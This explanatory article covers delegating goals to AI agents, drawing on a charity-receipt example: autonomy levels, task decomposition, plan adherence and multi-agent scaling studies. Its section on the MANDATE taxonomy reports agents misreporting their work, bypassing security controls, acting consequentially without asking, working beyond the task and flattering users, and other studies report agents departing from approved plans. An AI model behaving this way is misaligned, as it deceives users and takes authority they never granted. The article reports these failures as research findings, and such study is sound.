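# Delegating High-Level Goals to AI Systems: Decomposition, Checking and Responsibility

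## What changes when a person gives an AI system a goal instead of instructions?

Delegation means giving another party a task and some authority to decide how to do it. People now delegate to AI systems, chiefly those that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In fine-grained prompting, a person chooses each small step and looks at the result before asking for the next. In delegation by goal, the person states the outcome they want, and the system works out the steps, carries them out and often checks them.

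Delegating a goal requires an agent, an AI system that plans and uses tools to act rather than only answering questions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes agents as software systems that contain one or more AI models and act within an environment. Tools are the software that lets an agent take actions such as fetching information from a website or clicking a button on the user's behalf.

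A person who gives an AI system step-by-step instructions also decides the order of the work and what counts as finished, often without noticing. If the person gives a goal instead, those decisions still need to be made, and nobody will make them unless the system does.

### One job, written twice

Take an invented charity with 12,000 donors. Each donor needs a correct tax receipt for the past year's gifts, and the finance manager wants an AI system to do most of the work. Directing it in small steps, she might type these prompts over an afternoon:

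1. Here is the export of last year's gifts. How many gifts does it hold, and from how many donors?
2. Some donors appear twice under different spellings. List the likely duplicates and I'll tell you which to merge.
3. Compare the gifts with the bank statements and list every mismatch.
4. Remove the refunded gifts. For tickets to the spring dinner, subtract the value of the meal.
5. Add up what each donor gave.
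6. Draft a receipt with the wording I pasted from the tax authority's website.
7. Fill in the receipt for these 20 donors and show me.
8. Those look right. Make the rest and email all 12,000.

She did not have this list when she started. She added step 4 only because the mismatches she saw in the result of step 3 reminded her about the dinner tickets.

Her other option is to give an agent access to the donor database, the bank statements and the charity's email account, and to write a single line: "Get correct receipts to every donor by 15 January." To be correct, the receipts have to account for the refunds and the dinner and use the official wording. The line doesn't mention these requirements, so the agent has to work them out itself and may miss them.

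Comparing the two versions shows five separate jobs. The first is setting the goal. The second is decomposing it, which means breaking it into subtasks and working out their order and dependencies (receipts cannot go out before the totals exist). The third is setting the acceptance criteria, the stated conditions a result must meet. The last two are executing the subtasks and checking the results.

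| Job | Fine-grained prompting | Plan approval | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Person, often without stating it | Person | Person |
| Decomposing | Person | Agent proposes, person amends or approves | Agent |
| Setting acceptance criteria | Person, mostly in her head | Shared, if the plan includes them | Agent, beyond what the goal states |
| Executing | AI system, one step at a time | Agent | Agent |
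| Checking | Person, after each step | Person at agreed points, agent in between | Agent; person sees the outcome |

A person who gives an AI system a goal instead of detailed instructions hands over mostly judgement and little additional labour. The system was already doing the execution, such as typing and arithmetic, when it followed detailed instructions. With a goal, it also breaks down the task, sets the criteria for the result and checks the work.

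A person can delegate some of these jobs and keep others. The manager could let the agent plan everything and still compare the receipt totals with the bank statements herself. That check would be sensible to keep, because an agent that wrongly treats dinner tickets as counting in full will write receipts for the full price, and if it also sets the criteria and runs the checks, it may well confirm the full price as correct.

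Fine-grained prompting also leaves some output unchecked. The manager closely controlled the steps, but she read only 20 of the 12,000 receipts she sent and was already trusting the system for the rest.

### Who decides, who answers, and what counts as checked

Checking can mean verification or validation. Verification tests whether a result meets its acceptance criterion, as when a script compares the amount on every receipt with that donor's recorded gifts. Validation judges whether the result serves its intended purpose, which here means that a donor can use the receipt in a tax return. If the tax authority requires a sentence that nobody made into a criterion, all 12,000 receipts could match the database and still be useless for a tax return. A checked subtask is one whose result has passed verification by a person, a program or another AI system, though it may still fail validation.

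*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation involves assigning authority and responsibility and establishing accountability for the outcome, as well as dividing up a task. The charity example shows how these three differ from one another and from liability. Authority is permission to decide and act within stated limits. The agent may read the donor database and send receipts, but it may not alter a gift record. Responsibility is the duty to see that something is done properly, and the finance manager has that duty for the receipts even if she doesn't handle them herself. Accountability means having to explain and answer for an outcome, as she must when the trustees ask why 300 donors' receipts showed the wrong amount. Liability is a legal duty to bear the consequences of harm, usually by paying. If a tax authority fined the charity over the receipts,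 the charity would owe the money.

Authority can clearly pass to software, as it does when the manager connects the email account. Tomašev and colleagues also write of transferring responsibility and accountability to a human or an AI, but whether an AI system can hold either is much more disputable.

The delegator, the party that hands over the task, can also be a machine. In some systems, an agent called an orchestrator splits the goal into subtasks, gives each one to a worker agent, and assembles the results. The charity's agent might give the duplicate records to one worker and the bank statements to another, and the manager might never learn that the work was divided.

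### A scale for how much the person stays involved

Between eight prompts and one sentence lie many intermediate arrangements. Feng and colleagues sort them into five levels, each named after the role left to the user:

- **Operator.** The user does the long-term planning and the agent helps on request. The manager's eight prompts belong here.
- **Collaborator.** Both sides plan and both do some of the work. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and she can take over any piece of the work at any time.
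- **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. She can request changes, but she may have no way to edit the output or take the controls herself.
- **Approver.** The agent shows its plan only for information. It turns to the user when it hits an obstacle it cannot clear alone, needs a password or wants a signature on a consequential action.
- **Observer.** The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. She cannot otherwise steer.

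Plan approval, the middle column of the table above, covers parts of the collaborator and consultant levels. In a case like the charity's, full delegation mostly means the approver level, since a careful manager would want the agent to stop before sending the mass email. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of observer-level agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed test environments and for material so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

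The scale measures how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user, not how capable the agent is. A very capable agent that must ask before each action ranks low, while a program that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised ranks high. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and metrics, describes an older scale by Morris and colleagues (2023) in which autonomy rises as capabilities progress. Separating autonomy from capability is more useful to someone deciding how to get receipts out, because it makes the level of autonomy a setting that people choose.

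Feng and colleagues do not fully separate an agent's autonomy from its ability. To place an agent on the scale, they propose letting it attempt a set of tasks alone, then adding help in rounds until it reaches a pass mark. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. But a weak agent designed never to ask for anything would fail the solo round, so it would be placed lower than its design implies.

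The levels also reflect planning and interruption much more than checking. Suppose two receipt agents pause before sending. One waits until the manager has reconciled the totals against the bank records, and the other just shows her a button marked "Send". She counts as an approver in both cases, but only the first agent requires her to check the totals before she approves. Feng and colleagues list this problem, which they call "meaningless rubber stamping", among their open questions.

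Graduated scales of this kind are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme that sorts a company's in-house agents by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation. It adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for more rigorous controls as the level rises.

### Which tasks suit delegation

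The right level depends on the task, and Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics that bear on it. Four matter most for the choice between steps and goals. Verifiability is how easily someone can confirm a result. Programs can check a mathematical proof or formally specified code, whereas open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or extensive oversight. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects, which is much easier for a drafted email than a sent one. Criticality is how bad failure would be. Subjectivity is how far success depends on taste, and for highly subjective work the person usually has to react to drafts along the way. The parts of the receipts job differ on these characteristics. The amounts are easy to verify and matter a great deal, and the drafts are easy to redo, but nobody can unsend 12,000 emails. A thank-you note at the bottom would be largely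 a matter of taste. So a single level for the whole job is probably a mistake. The manager can leave the adding-up to the agent, look at a draft of the note, and withhold authority to send the emails until she has done her own check.

### How often people hand over whole tasks

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes usage data in its Economic Index series and related studies. Most of the figures come from classifiers, AI models that read and label samples of user sessions. The figures cover only Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic sells the product being studied, but the data are detailed and go back to January 2025.

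The most recent figure comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Anthropic is an extreme case of AI adoption, and the ratio does not measure who planned the work.

In its newest Index report, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) looked at customers more widely and rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in ordinary chat and Cowork, another of its agent products. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. The clearest case is blog posts, which took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the median chat or Cowork conversation but a single human prompt in the median Claude Code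 session. A gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions on its Sonnet models, which suggests that the product people use affects how much they delegate, probably more than the model does.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), also from June, matches the five jobs more closely. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, labeled each as planning or execution, and attributed it to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions. Planning here includes what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, so it combines the goal, part of the decomposition and the acceptance criteria. Even so, the typical user had not handed over the whole job. Claude took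 about 16 actions per prompt where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. The study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. People presumably plan less there, so their share of planning decisions across all use may be lower than 70%.

The earlier Index reports sort conversations on the chat service Claude.ai by style. In a "directive" conversation, the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. "Automated" use includes directive conversations and simple feedback loops, while "augmented" use covers iterating on work, learning and getting feedback. None of these categories quite matches delegation by goal, since even a request like "Translate this document" counts as directive, though it leaves almost nothing to decompose.

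Anthropic's March report (2026), which used February data, found that augmented use had risen slightly on Claude.ai. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a set of secondary notes on that report, gives the shares as 53% augmented and 44% automated. According to the same notes, people who had signed up at least six months earlier handed over whole tasks ("directive" use) in 29.4% of their conversations, compared with 38.1% for newer users. Anthropic took this as evidence against its earlier guess that experienced users would automate more. But it cautioned that early adopters may differ from later users in other ways, and that people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data.

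Anthropic (2026) reported in January that the share of directive conversations on Claude.ai rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025. Second-hand accounts often misattribute this rise to Claude Code. By November the share had fallen to 32%, and augmented use (52%) again exceeded automated use (45%). Anthropic suggested that new features such as file creation and persistent memory may have encouraged more collaborative use. It still considered the underlying trend upward, since automated use had been 41% in January 2025, but concluded that the August spike had overstated the speed of the increase.

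In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of uses as automated among businesses that build Claude into their own software, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai.

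## How does an AI system turn a goal into subtasks?

Long before language models existed, programs could break goals into subtasks using recipes that people wrote. *HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) reports that most practical planning systems of the previous fifteen years were based on this technique, called hierarchical task network planning.

The planner works with two kinds of task. A primitive task is an action that the system can carry out directly, such as sending one email. A compound task, such as "prepare a donor's receipt", is too big to carry out directly. It needs a method, which is a recipe that replaces it with smaller tasks and sets their order. A method can have preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the planner may use it. For example, somebody at the charity might write two methods for calculating the amount on a receipt. One would apply to donors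 who only gave money, and would add up their gifts. The other would apply to donors who bought a dinner ticket, and would subtract the value of the meal before adding.

The planner starts from the goal, picks a compound task, uses a method whose preconditions hold to replace it with subtasks, and repeats this until only primitive tasks remain. If the chosen tasks conflict, it backs up and tries another method. Erol, Hendler and Nau proved in *UMCP* that a procedure of this kind is sound and complete, meaning that every plan it returns solves the problem as written and that it will find a solution if one exists. Both guarantees are relative to the methods it is given. If the only method anyone wrote adds up all payments, the planner will return a valid plan that gives the dinner guests wrong receipts.

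*On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* recounts a proof that the hierarchy makes planning undecidable in general, even though it was supposed to make planning easier by including knowledge about what is worth trying in each method. Undecidable means that no program can always tell whether a plan exists. A method may contain the same task it breaks down, so a planner can keep splitting tasks forever.

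### What language models changed

A language model can write the methods itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the orchestrator and worker design as one in which the model decides how to split the task, whereas older software followed a hard-coded split. The guide recommends this design for problems whose subtasks nobody can list in advance. The charity manager's problem was like this, because she thought of the dinner tickets only when she saw the mismatches.

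A model's plan comes without proof that its steps will achieve the goal, and usually without preconditions that a program could test. Some designers therefore keep part of the old arrangement. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study on value-added tax, the order of the subtasks is fixed, and ordinary code assigns them, checks the results and triggers retries. Language models only do the subtasks. A charity that issues receipts every year could probably work this way from the second year on.

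A system first has to decide whether to split a goal at all. Tomašev and colleagues criticize existing methods for relying on simple heuristics. One example is the scoring rule in *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026), a framework for small language models. The rule rates a request from 0 to 10 on its length, the number of requirements, the range of subjects, the tools needed and the depth of reasoning. It counts conjunctions and list items as signs of separate requirements, and estimates depth of reasoning from words such as "analyze" or "design". Requests that score above a threshold go to several agents. People who delegate by goal tend to write short requests, such as "Get correct receipts to every donor by 15 January". That request has nine words and no conjunctions, so it would score low however much work it involves.

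### From one line to a plan

Designs vary, but the current procedure looks roughly like this:

```
achieve(goal, context):
    aim   = restate the goal, with what counts as done
    facts = gather what the work needs from context and tools
    plan  = propose subtasks and the dependencies between them
    while plan has unfinished subtasks:
        for each subtask whose prerequisites are done:  # parallel if possible
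            brief = subtask + relevant facts + earlier results it needs
            if subtask is atomic:  result = new worker(brief)
            else:                  result = achieve(subtask, brief)
            if result passes:      record it
            else:                  retry, or revise the rest of the plan
    return the results, combined and compared with aim
```

For the charity, restating the goal means working out what "correct" requires, and gathering context means reading the donor database and the tax authority's rules. The agent might then produce this plan:

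```
Get correct receipts to every donor by 15 January
├── A. Establish what each donor gave
│   ├── A1. Merge duplicate donor records
│   ├── A2. Match gifts to bank statements
│   └── A3. Remove refunds, subtract dinners     [after A2]
├── B. Settle what a receipt must contain
│   ├── B1. Find the tax authority's wording
│   └── B2. Draft the template                   [after B1]
├── C. Produce the receipts
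│   ├── C1. Total the gifts per donor            [after A1, A3]
│   ├── C2. Fill in 12,000 receipts              [after B2, C1]
│   └── C3. Compare amounts with gift records    [after C2]
└── D. Deliver them
    ├── D1. Get the manager's approval           [after C3]
    └── D2. Send the emails                      [after D1]
```

The notes in brackets are the dependencies. They link subtasks on different branches, so systems store them as a graph and not only as a tree. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), the planner draws this graph without regard to which workers are available. A separate component then summarises how well the available workers suit each subtask, and the planner uses the summary to decide whether to give the subtask to one worker or have several debate it or review each other's results.

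A subtask is atomic if the system will not split it further. Designers choose where the splitting stops. MAKER, an experimental system for very long tasks, splits them into single steps. Another common rule is to split until someone or something can check each part.

Each worker then receives a brief and the tools and permissions its subtask needs. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), which combines the older planning technique with language models, assigns an orchestrator to each of the smallest subtasks. The orchestrator's context contains the original task, the subtask's objective, descriptions of the larger tasks above it and summaries of the results it depends on. As reports come in, the orchestrator can send out more workers, wait, or finish. If a report leaves a gap or contains a disputed claim, the orchestrator can start a further search or a verification step. If time runs out, it returns the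 findings it can support and lists the gaps.

Some failures lead to a retry rather than a new plan. The orchestrator in the VAT pilot retries a subtask when the output fails validation, is incomplete or takes too long. If the subtask still fails after a fixed number of retries, the orchestrator marks the case as failed and keeps the record for later analysis.

The graph also determines how much time parallel work can save. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary computer screens, divides the total number of steps by the number in the longest chain of dependent steps and reports an average ratio of 2.13. The charity's plan has ten small subtasks, and its longest chain (A2, A3, C1, C2, C3, D1, D2) contains seven of them. If all ten took equally long, parallel work would make the job only about 1.4 times faster.

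### What separate contexts gain and lose

A model's context is the text it works from when producing its next output, including instructions, documents and earlier results. An agent that did the charity's whole job alone would accumulate gift records, bank statements and tax rules in one context, and most of that text would be irrelevant at any given moment. A separate worker's context contains only its brief and whatever it looks up. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, file searches improved when each worker had a single file, because the contents of other files no longer interfered.

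The same study found that separation did harm on some tasks. Some questions depended on what a web page looked like, which a written subtask could not convey. Workers that had to edit one shared document interfered with each other.

A missing shared assumption is harder to spot. Suppose the worker on A1 merges a married couple into one record because they have the same surname and address, which would be sensible for a mailing list. The worker on C2 treats each record as one taxpayer, so the couple gets a single receipt in one name. Each worker has followed its brief, and the check in C3 will show that the amount matches the records. A single agent would at least have seen both decisions.

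*OrchestraBench* (2026) provides evidence that misunderstandings of this kind spread from one stage of a pipeline to later ones. As the number of stages rose from three to seven, the average spread of errors of meaning rose from 0.93 to 4.67, while tool faults did not spread at all. This is presumably because a failed tool call is easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer.

But splitting a task also leaves intermediate results that someone can check. In another *OrchestraBench* experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 20 small arithmetic problems twice, once in one go and once by planning three steps. It got the final answers right both ways, but its output contained all the intermediate results when it planned and only 37% of them when it worked in one go. Someone looking for the charity's merged couple would need those results.

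### Do agents follow their own plans?

Under plan approval, the manager reads and agrees to the agent's plan, which helps only if the agent then follows it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do so, using three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) and four benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. ALFWorld simulates household chores in text, Mind2Web and WebArena consist of website tasks, and SWE-bench Verified involves repairing real software.

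They compared three arrangements:

- **No plan.** The agent picks one action at a time in light of the last result.
- **Plan as text.** The agent writes a plan first. The plan then sits in its context while it picks actions in the same way as before.
- **Enforced plan.** The agent chooses one of four planning styles, and a program built for that style runs the steps. The styles are a fixed list, a list revised after each step, an orchestrator with workers, and a search that carries out several complete plans and keeps the best result.

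A rule-based checker compared each plan-as-text run with its plan. A run passed if every step that the rules could score happened in the declared order, and extra actions between steps were allowed. On ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, the pass rate ranged from 12.1% (Gemma on SWE-bench) to 44.6% (DeepSeek on Mind2Web). The abstract gives 22–45%, which leaves out Gemma's SWE-bench result. Pass rates were higher on WebArena, at 42% to 68% in the study's main table, though the accompanying text gives different figures.

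The models did much worse on long plans. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is expected because one missed step fails the whole run, but the charity's plan has ten steps, which puts it in the longest group.

The checker's judgments are rough. Oota and colleagues compared them with those of two human judges on 100 ALFWorld runs and got kappa values of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The two people agreed with each other only slightly more (0.35), so whether an agent has followed its plan seems to be partly subjective. The trend with length is easier to trust than any single percentage.

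In this study, agents mostly did better when software held them to their plan, though an agent that departs from its plan may have a good reason. DeepSeek completed 44% of the ALFWorld tasks with no plan, 48% with a plan given as text, and 84% when a program enforced the orchestrator and worker style. Search reached 92%, the figure in the abstract, but it gets several attempts at each task. The gaps were much smaller on SWE-bench, where the same three arrangements scored 38%, 36% and 44%.

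Those enforced results were obtained using one style for every task. When DeepSeek chose the style itself, it scored 72% on ALFWorld. Across the study, the models' choices suited individual tasks no better than if the same choices had been randomly shuffled among the tasks.

How convincing a plan looked also did little to predict whether the task would succeed. Oota and colleagues had another model grade the ALFWorld plans, and the correlation between a plan's grade and the task's success never exceeded 0.18. Average grades were mostly high, which leaves less variation to correlate, and a finance manager might judge a plan for her own charity better than the model did. But a sensible-looking plan still isn't strong evidence that the receipts will be right.

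### When splitting makes the result worse

Carrying out subtasks faithfully doesn't help if the goal should not have been split. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams, and its expanded version covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. A journal version has since appeared as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The models date from 2025 or earlier. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so each extra agent left less for the others.

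The largest gain was in financial analysis, where the average success rate rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for an orchestrator with workers, a relative improvement of 80.8%. This work divides well among agents, since one can study regulatory news while others read company filings or assess the effect on operations.

On PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting tasks, every team did worse than a single agent. Single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time and teams between 17.0% and 34.6%, a relative loss of 39% to 70%. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. An orchestrator assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every worker could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs used up budget without contributing anything.

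The way a team of agents is arranged affects how errors spread. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple model in which each of *n* workers makes an error with probability *p*, and one uncaught error makes the whole team fail. The team then fails at most *n* times as often as a single agent. If an orchestrator catches a share *d* of the errors, this limit falls to *n*(1 − *d*) times. With four workers, the orchestrator would have to catch three quarters of the errors to bring the limit down to a single agent's failure rate.

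Kim and colleagues tested four team arrangements on all six of their benchmarks. The failure ratios in the table are calculated from the average success rates.

| Arrangement | How results meet a check | Success | Extra turns | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Agent's own review only | 46.6% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent workers | None, outputs simply joined | 37.0% | 58% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
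| Peers in debate | Agents challenge each other | 47.7% | 263% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator and workers | Orchestrator cross-checks | 46.3% | 285% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator plus peer contact | Both | 45.2% | 515% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The trace-level factor of 17.2 for independent workers estimates, from the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. It is easy to misread as independent workers failing 17 times as often, but single agents already failed 53% of the time, so no arrangement could fail even twice as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of actual failures at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above what their own success rates imply.

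Independent, unchecked workers did somewhat worse than a single agent. Workers under an orchestrator did about as well as a single agent on average, but took nearly four times as many turns. The orchestrator did recover some of the information lost when agents work in separate contexts. Agents failed to use something already established at a rate of 8.3% with an orchestrator, compared with 24.1% for independent workers and 16–25% at baseline.

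Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule fitted 94% of 16 further combinations of model and benchmark. However, the study has only six benchmarks, and once the analysis allows for this, the term that expresses this limit is no longer a statistically confirmed effect. Kim and colleagues call it a directional pattern.

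*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) later tested the rule in customer service and found no support for half of it. In the two cases where the single agent was weak enough that the rule predicted a gain from using a team, the team lost by 13 and 22 percentage points. The team's planner had never seen the tool definitions, and its instructions drifted from what the database agent did. Customers also reveal their needs turn by turn, so nobody can split the task in advance. These results don't refute the rule, because there were only two such cases and a model played the customer. Using a different simulated customer turned one tie near the 45% line into a 10-point win for the team.

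Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, raises a more general problem with claims that teams of agents outperform single agents. Five agents that talk to each other also make five times as many attempts, so comparing them with a single attempt attributes the gains from repetition to discussion. In one set of results he reanalysed, a single attempt averaged 67.0% accuracy, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a plain majority vote over five separate answers 74.7%. His audit of nine studies, including that of Kim and colleagues, found that teams were 4.2 percentage points behind on average when the single agent had repeated attempts or a matched budget. However, several of these studies tested debate over a shared question, which differs from dividing up a goal.

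How the parts of a job depend on each other seems a better guide to dividing it than the number of agents. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for "bridge" links in the dependency graph, whose removal would separate the work into independent parts. Separate workers tended to help where such links joined loosely connected parts, while a single agent often handled tightly connected work better. Adding agents or further levels of splitting did not reliably help. In the charity's plan, branch B passes only the finished template to the rest of the job, so it could go to a separate worker. The subtasks in branch A all concern the same gifts and donors, and the case of the merged couple suggests keeping those subtasks with whoever fills in the receipts.

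Some newer systems keep improving as they add agents. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains up to 128 agents when they share a store of findings. Conventional teams showed diminishing or negative returns, which the paper attributes to agents reading too much of each other's output. Coordination can also use few tokens (the units of text that models process). In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), a system for automated research used over 99% of its tokens on the workers' own search.

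The largest teams appear in *Agensh* (2026), where agents had six hours to reproduce existing software. The average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128, using the same model. On one program, pandoc, it rose from 33.9% with one agent to 55.1% with 1,024. But 128 agents can do far more computing in six hours than one can, so the gain may come as much from the extra computation as from dividing the work. This distinction matters less to someone who has a deadline and can pay for the extra computation.

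## How much should the person spell out?

An agent can split a goal badly because it plans poorly, or because the person left out something it needed. The charity manager's one-line request for correct receipts, for example, leaves out the dinner tickets. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls a request underspecified if it lacks information that even an expert would need to produce a successful solution. The manager's request fits this definition because nobody could work out the value of the meal from the word "correct". It also leaves out the order of the work, but any competent bookkeeper could settle that.

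*LHAW* (2026), a method for removing information from test tasks in a controlled way, distinguishes missing goals, constraints, inputs and context. For the charity, these might be what counts as a correct receipt (goal), the rule that nothing goes out without approval (constraint), which records to trust (input), and the fact that the spring dinner took place (context). *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which reuses some of these tasks, notes that a gap can make the agent fail, make no difference, or lead to valid work that the person did not want. A neat receipt for the full price of a dinner ticket roughly fits the last case, and it is easy to miss.

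Detail prevents wrong guesses of this kind, but it takes time to write and can rule out a better method. If the manager told the agent to find duplicate donors by comparing spellings, she would stop it from comparing bank account numbers, which might work better. With a short goal, the agent could choose that method, but it could also guess wrong about the dinner. A short goal may also suit a delegator who would rather not know how the work gets done.

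Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, argues that people often can't write good instructions at the outset because much of what they know about a task is tacit, meaning they learned it from experience and have never put it into words. He advises directing the AI system in small steps first, learning from its mistakes what the instructions need to contain, and delegating once the task is well understood. He also warns that imposing structure early makes people less likely to notice what it leaves out. The argument is conceptual, hasn't been tested by experiment, and assumes an expert user who can judge the output. But it fits the charity example, where the manager remembered the dinner only partway through her eight prompts.

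### What users complain about

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents, written by some 83,000 people in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers looked for cases where an agent handled a delegated task in a way its user did not expect, such as going beyond the request or reporting work it had not done. They excluded cases where the agent couldn't do the task.

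The researchers drafted categories from 120 posts, used a language model to look for categories they had missed, and then had a model label the whole collection. That model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The resulting taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Running without progress 15.4%, using too many resources 9.1%, stopping too early 4.5% |
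| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignored instructions 13.0%, departures from the plan 11.5%, unexpected plans 1.8%, failure to adapt to events 0.5% |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | False accounts of the agent's actions 10.3%, its working environment 3.2%, its tools 3.1%, its sources 0.8% |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | Work outside the task 7.5%, consequential acts without asking 4.2%, bypassed security controls 1.3%, needless questions 1.2%, leaving the assigned role 0.8%, improper delegation to other agents 0.6% |
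| Social norms | 6.8% | Overconfidence 3.6%, giving in to the user against the evidence 1.4%, flattery or excessive apology 1.3%, generous self-assessment 0.5% |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | (single category) |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | (single category: apparent success that misses the user's purpose) |

Ignored instructions and departures from the plan make up almost a quarter of the failures. In many of these cases the user had already spelled out what they wanted or approved a plan, so more detail might not have helped. More detail seems more likely to help when an agent works outside the task or takes consequential actions without asking, because the user could have set a limit in advance. Running without progress, the largest category, has an easy partial remedy. One user surveyed by Mittal and colleagues now gives agents explicit limits on time and the number of attempts.

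Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31.4% of all failures to 20.7%, while the share of termination and resource failures rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions and that users responded by delegating larger tasks, which gave agents more room to waste time and money. This is plausible, but because these figures are shares of a total, the adherence share could have fallen just because people complained more about other things.

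These percentages don't measure how likely an agent is to fail in a particular way. People choose what to post on Reddit and probably favour frustrating or strange failures. Two communities, one about Claude and one about models that people run on their own computers, supplied 57% of the posts, and coding dominates the data. In a hand-checked sample of 95 posts, the labelling model was usually right when it reported a failure (average precision 0.95), but it missed about a third of the failures.

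Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each read short scenarios for five of the categories and reported whether they had experienced that failure, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. How often respondents had experienced each category was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit (a rank correlation of 0.03). For example, agents giving in to the user against the evidence made up only 1.4% of the Reddit failures, but 15 of the 17 people who rated that category had experienced it. Before they saw any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure from memory.

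The survey also found that people tended to rate more severe failures as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). Bypassing security controls was rated most severe, at 4.24 out of 5, and fell in the harder-to-notice half of the categories, along with taking consequential actions without asking and giving false accounts of the agent's actions. These ratings are judgements about scenarios, with only 14 to 17 raters per category. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible, so some of the pattern may come from fear of the unfamiliar. Still, the pattern counts against writing a one-line goal and planning to correct whatever goes wrong, because the worst mistakes may go unnoticed.

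Changing the instructions was the most common long-term remedy respondents described, at 36% of the total. They tended instead to change an agent's permissions when it had overstepped its authority, and to check by hand when it had misreported its work.

### Writing a specification

A written specification sets out the goal, the relevant facts, the limits and the acceptance criteria before work starts. The best evidence for writing one is indirect and comes from software repair, where automated tests can show whether the agent succeeded. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) took descriptions of real software faults and had GPT-5 rewrite them with one to three kinds of information removed. Across 700 cases, a coding agent solved 43.8% with the full descriptions and 23.7% with the reduced ones. The agent ran on a single mid-sized model, Seed OSS 36B, and a stronger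 model might recover more of the missing information by investigating. The comparison also doesn't show whether adding detail to a complete description would help.

Of the details people might leave out, information about the error itself, such as the exact error message, had the strongest association with success. Guidance on how to make the repair came second, ranking above a description of the behaviour the user wanted. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order is only suggestive, but it doesn't fit well with the common advice to state the outcome without specifying the method. A concrete case can convey a lot of information. For the charity, the closest equivalent to an error message might be one real donor's dinner payment beside the amount her receipt should show.

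Other details are unnecessary for an agent that can look them up. In *Ambig-SWE*, agents could ask which files needed changing or find this out from the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the faults for which it obtained the file locations and 37.9% of the others. It asked in only 9% of cases, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 gained much less, and Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with the locations than without them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen would search the code for the locations even after being told them.

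### Asking questions before the work starts

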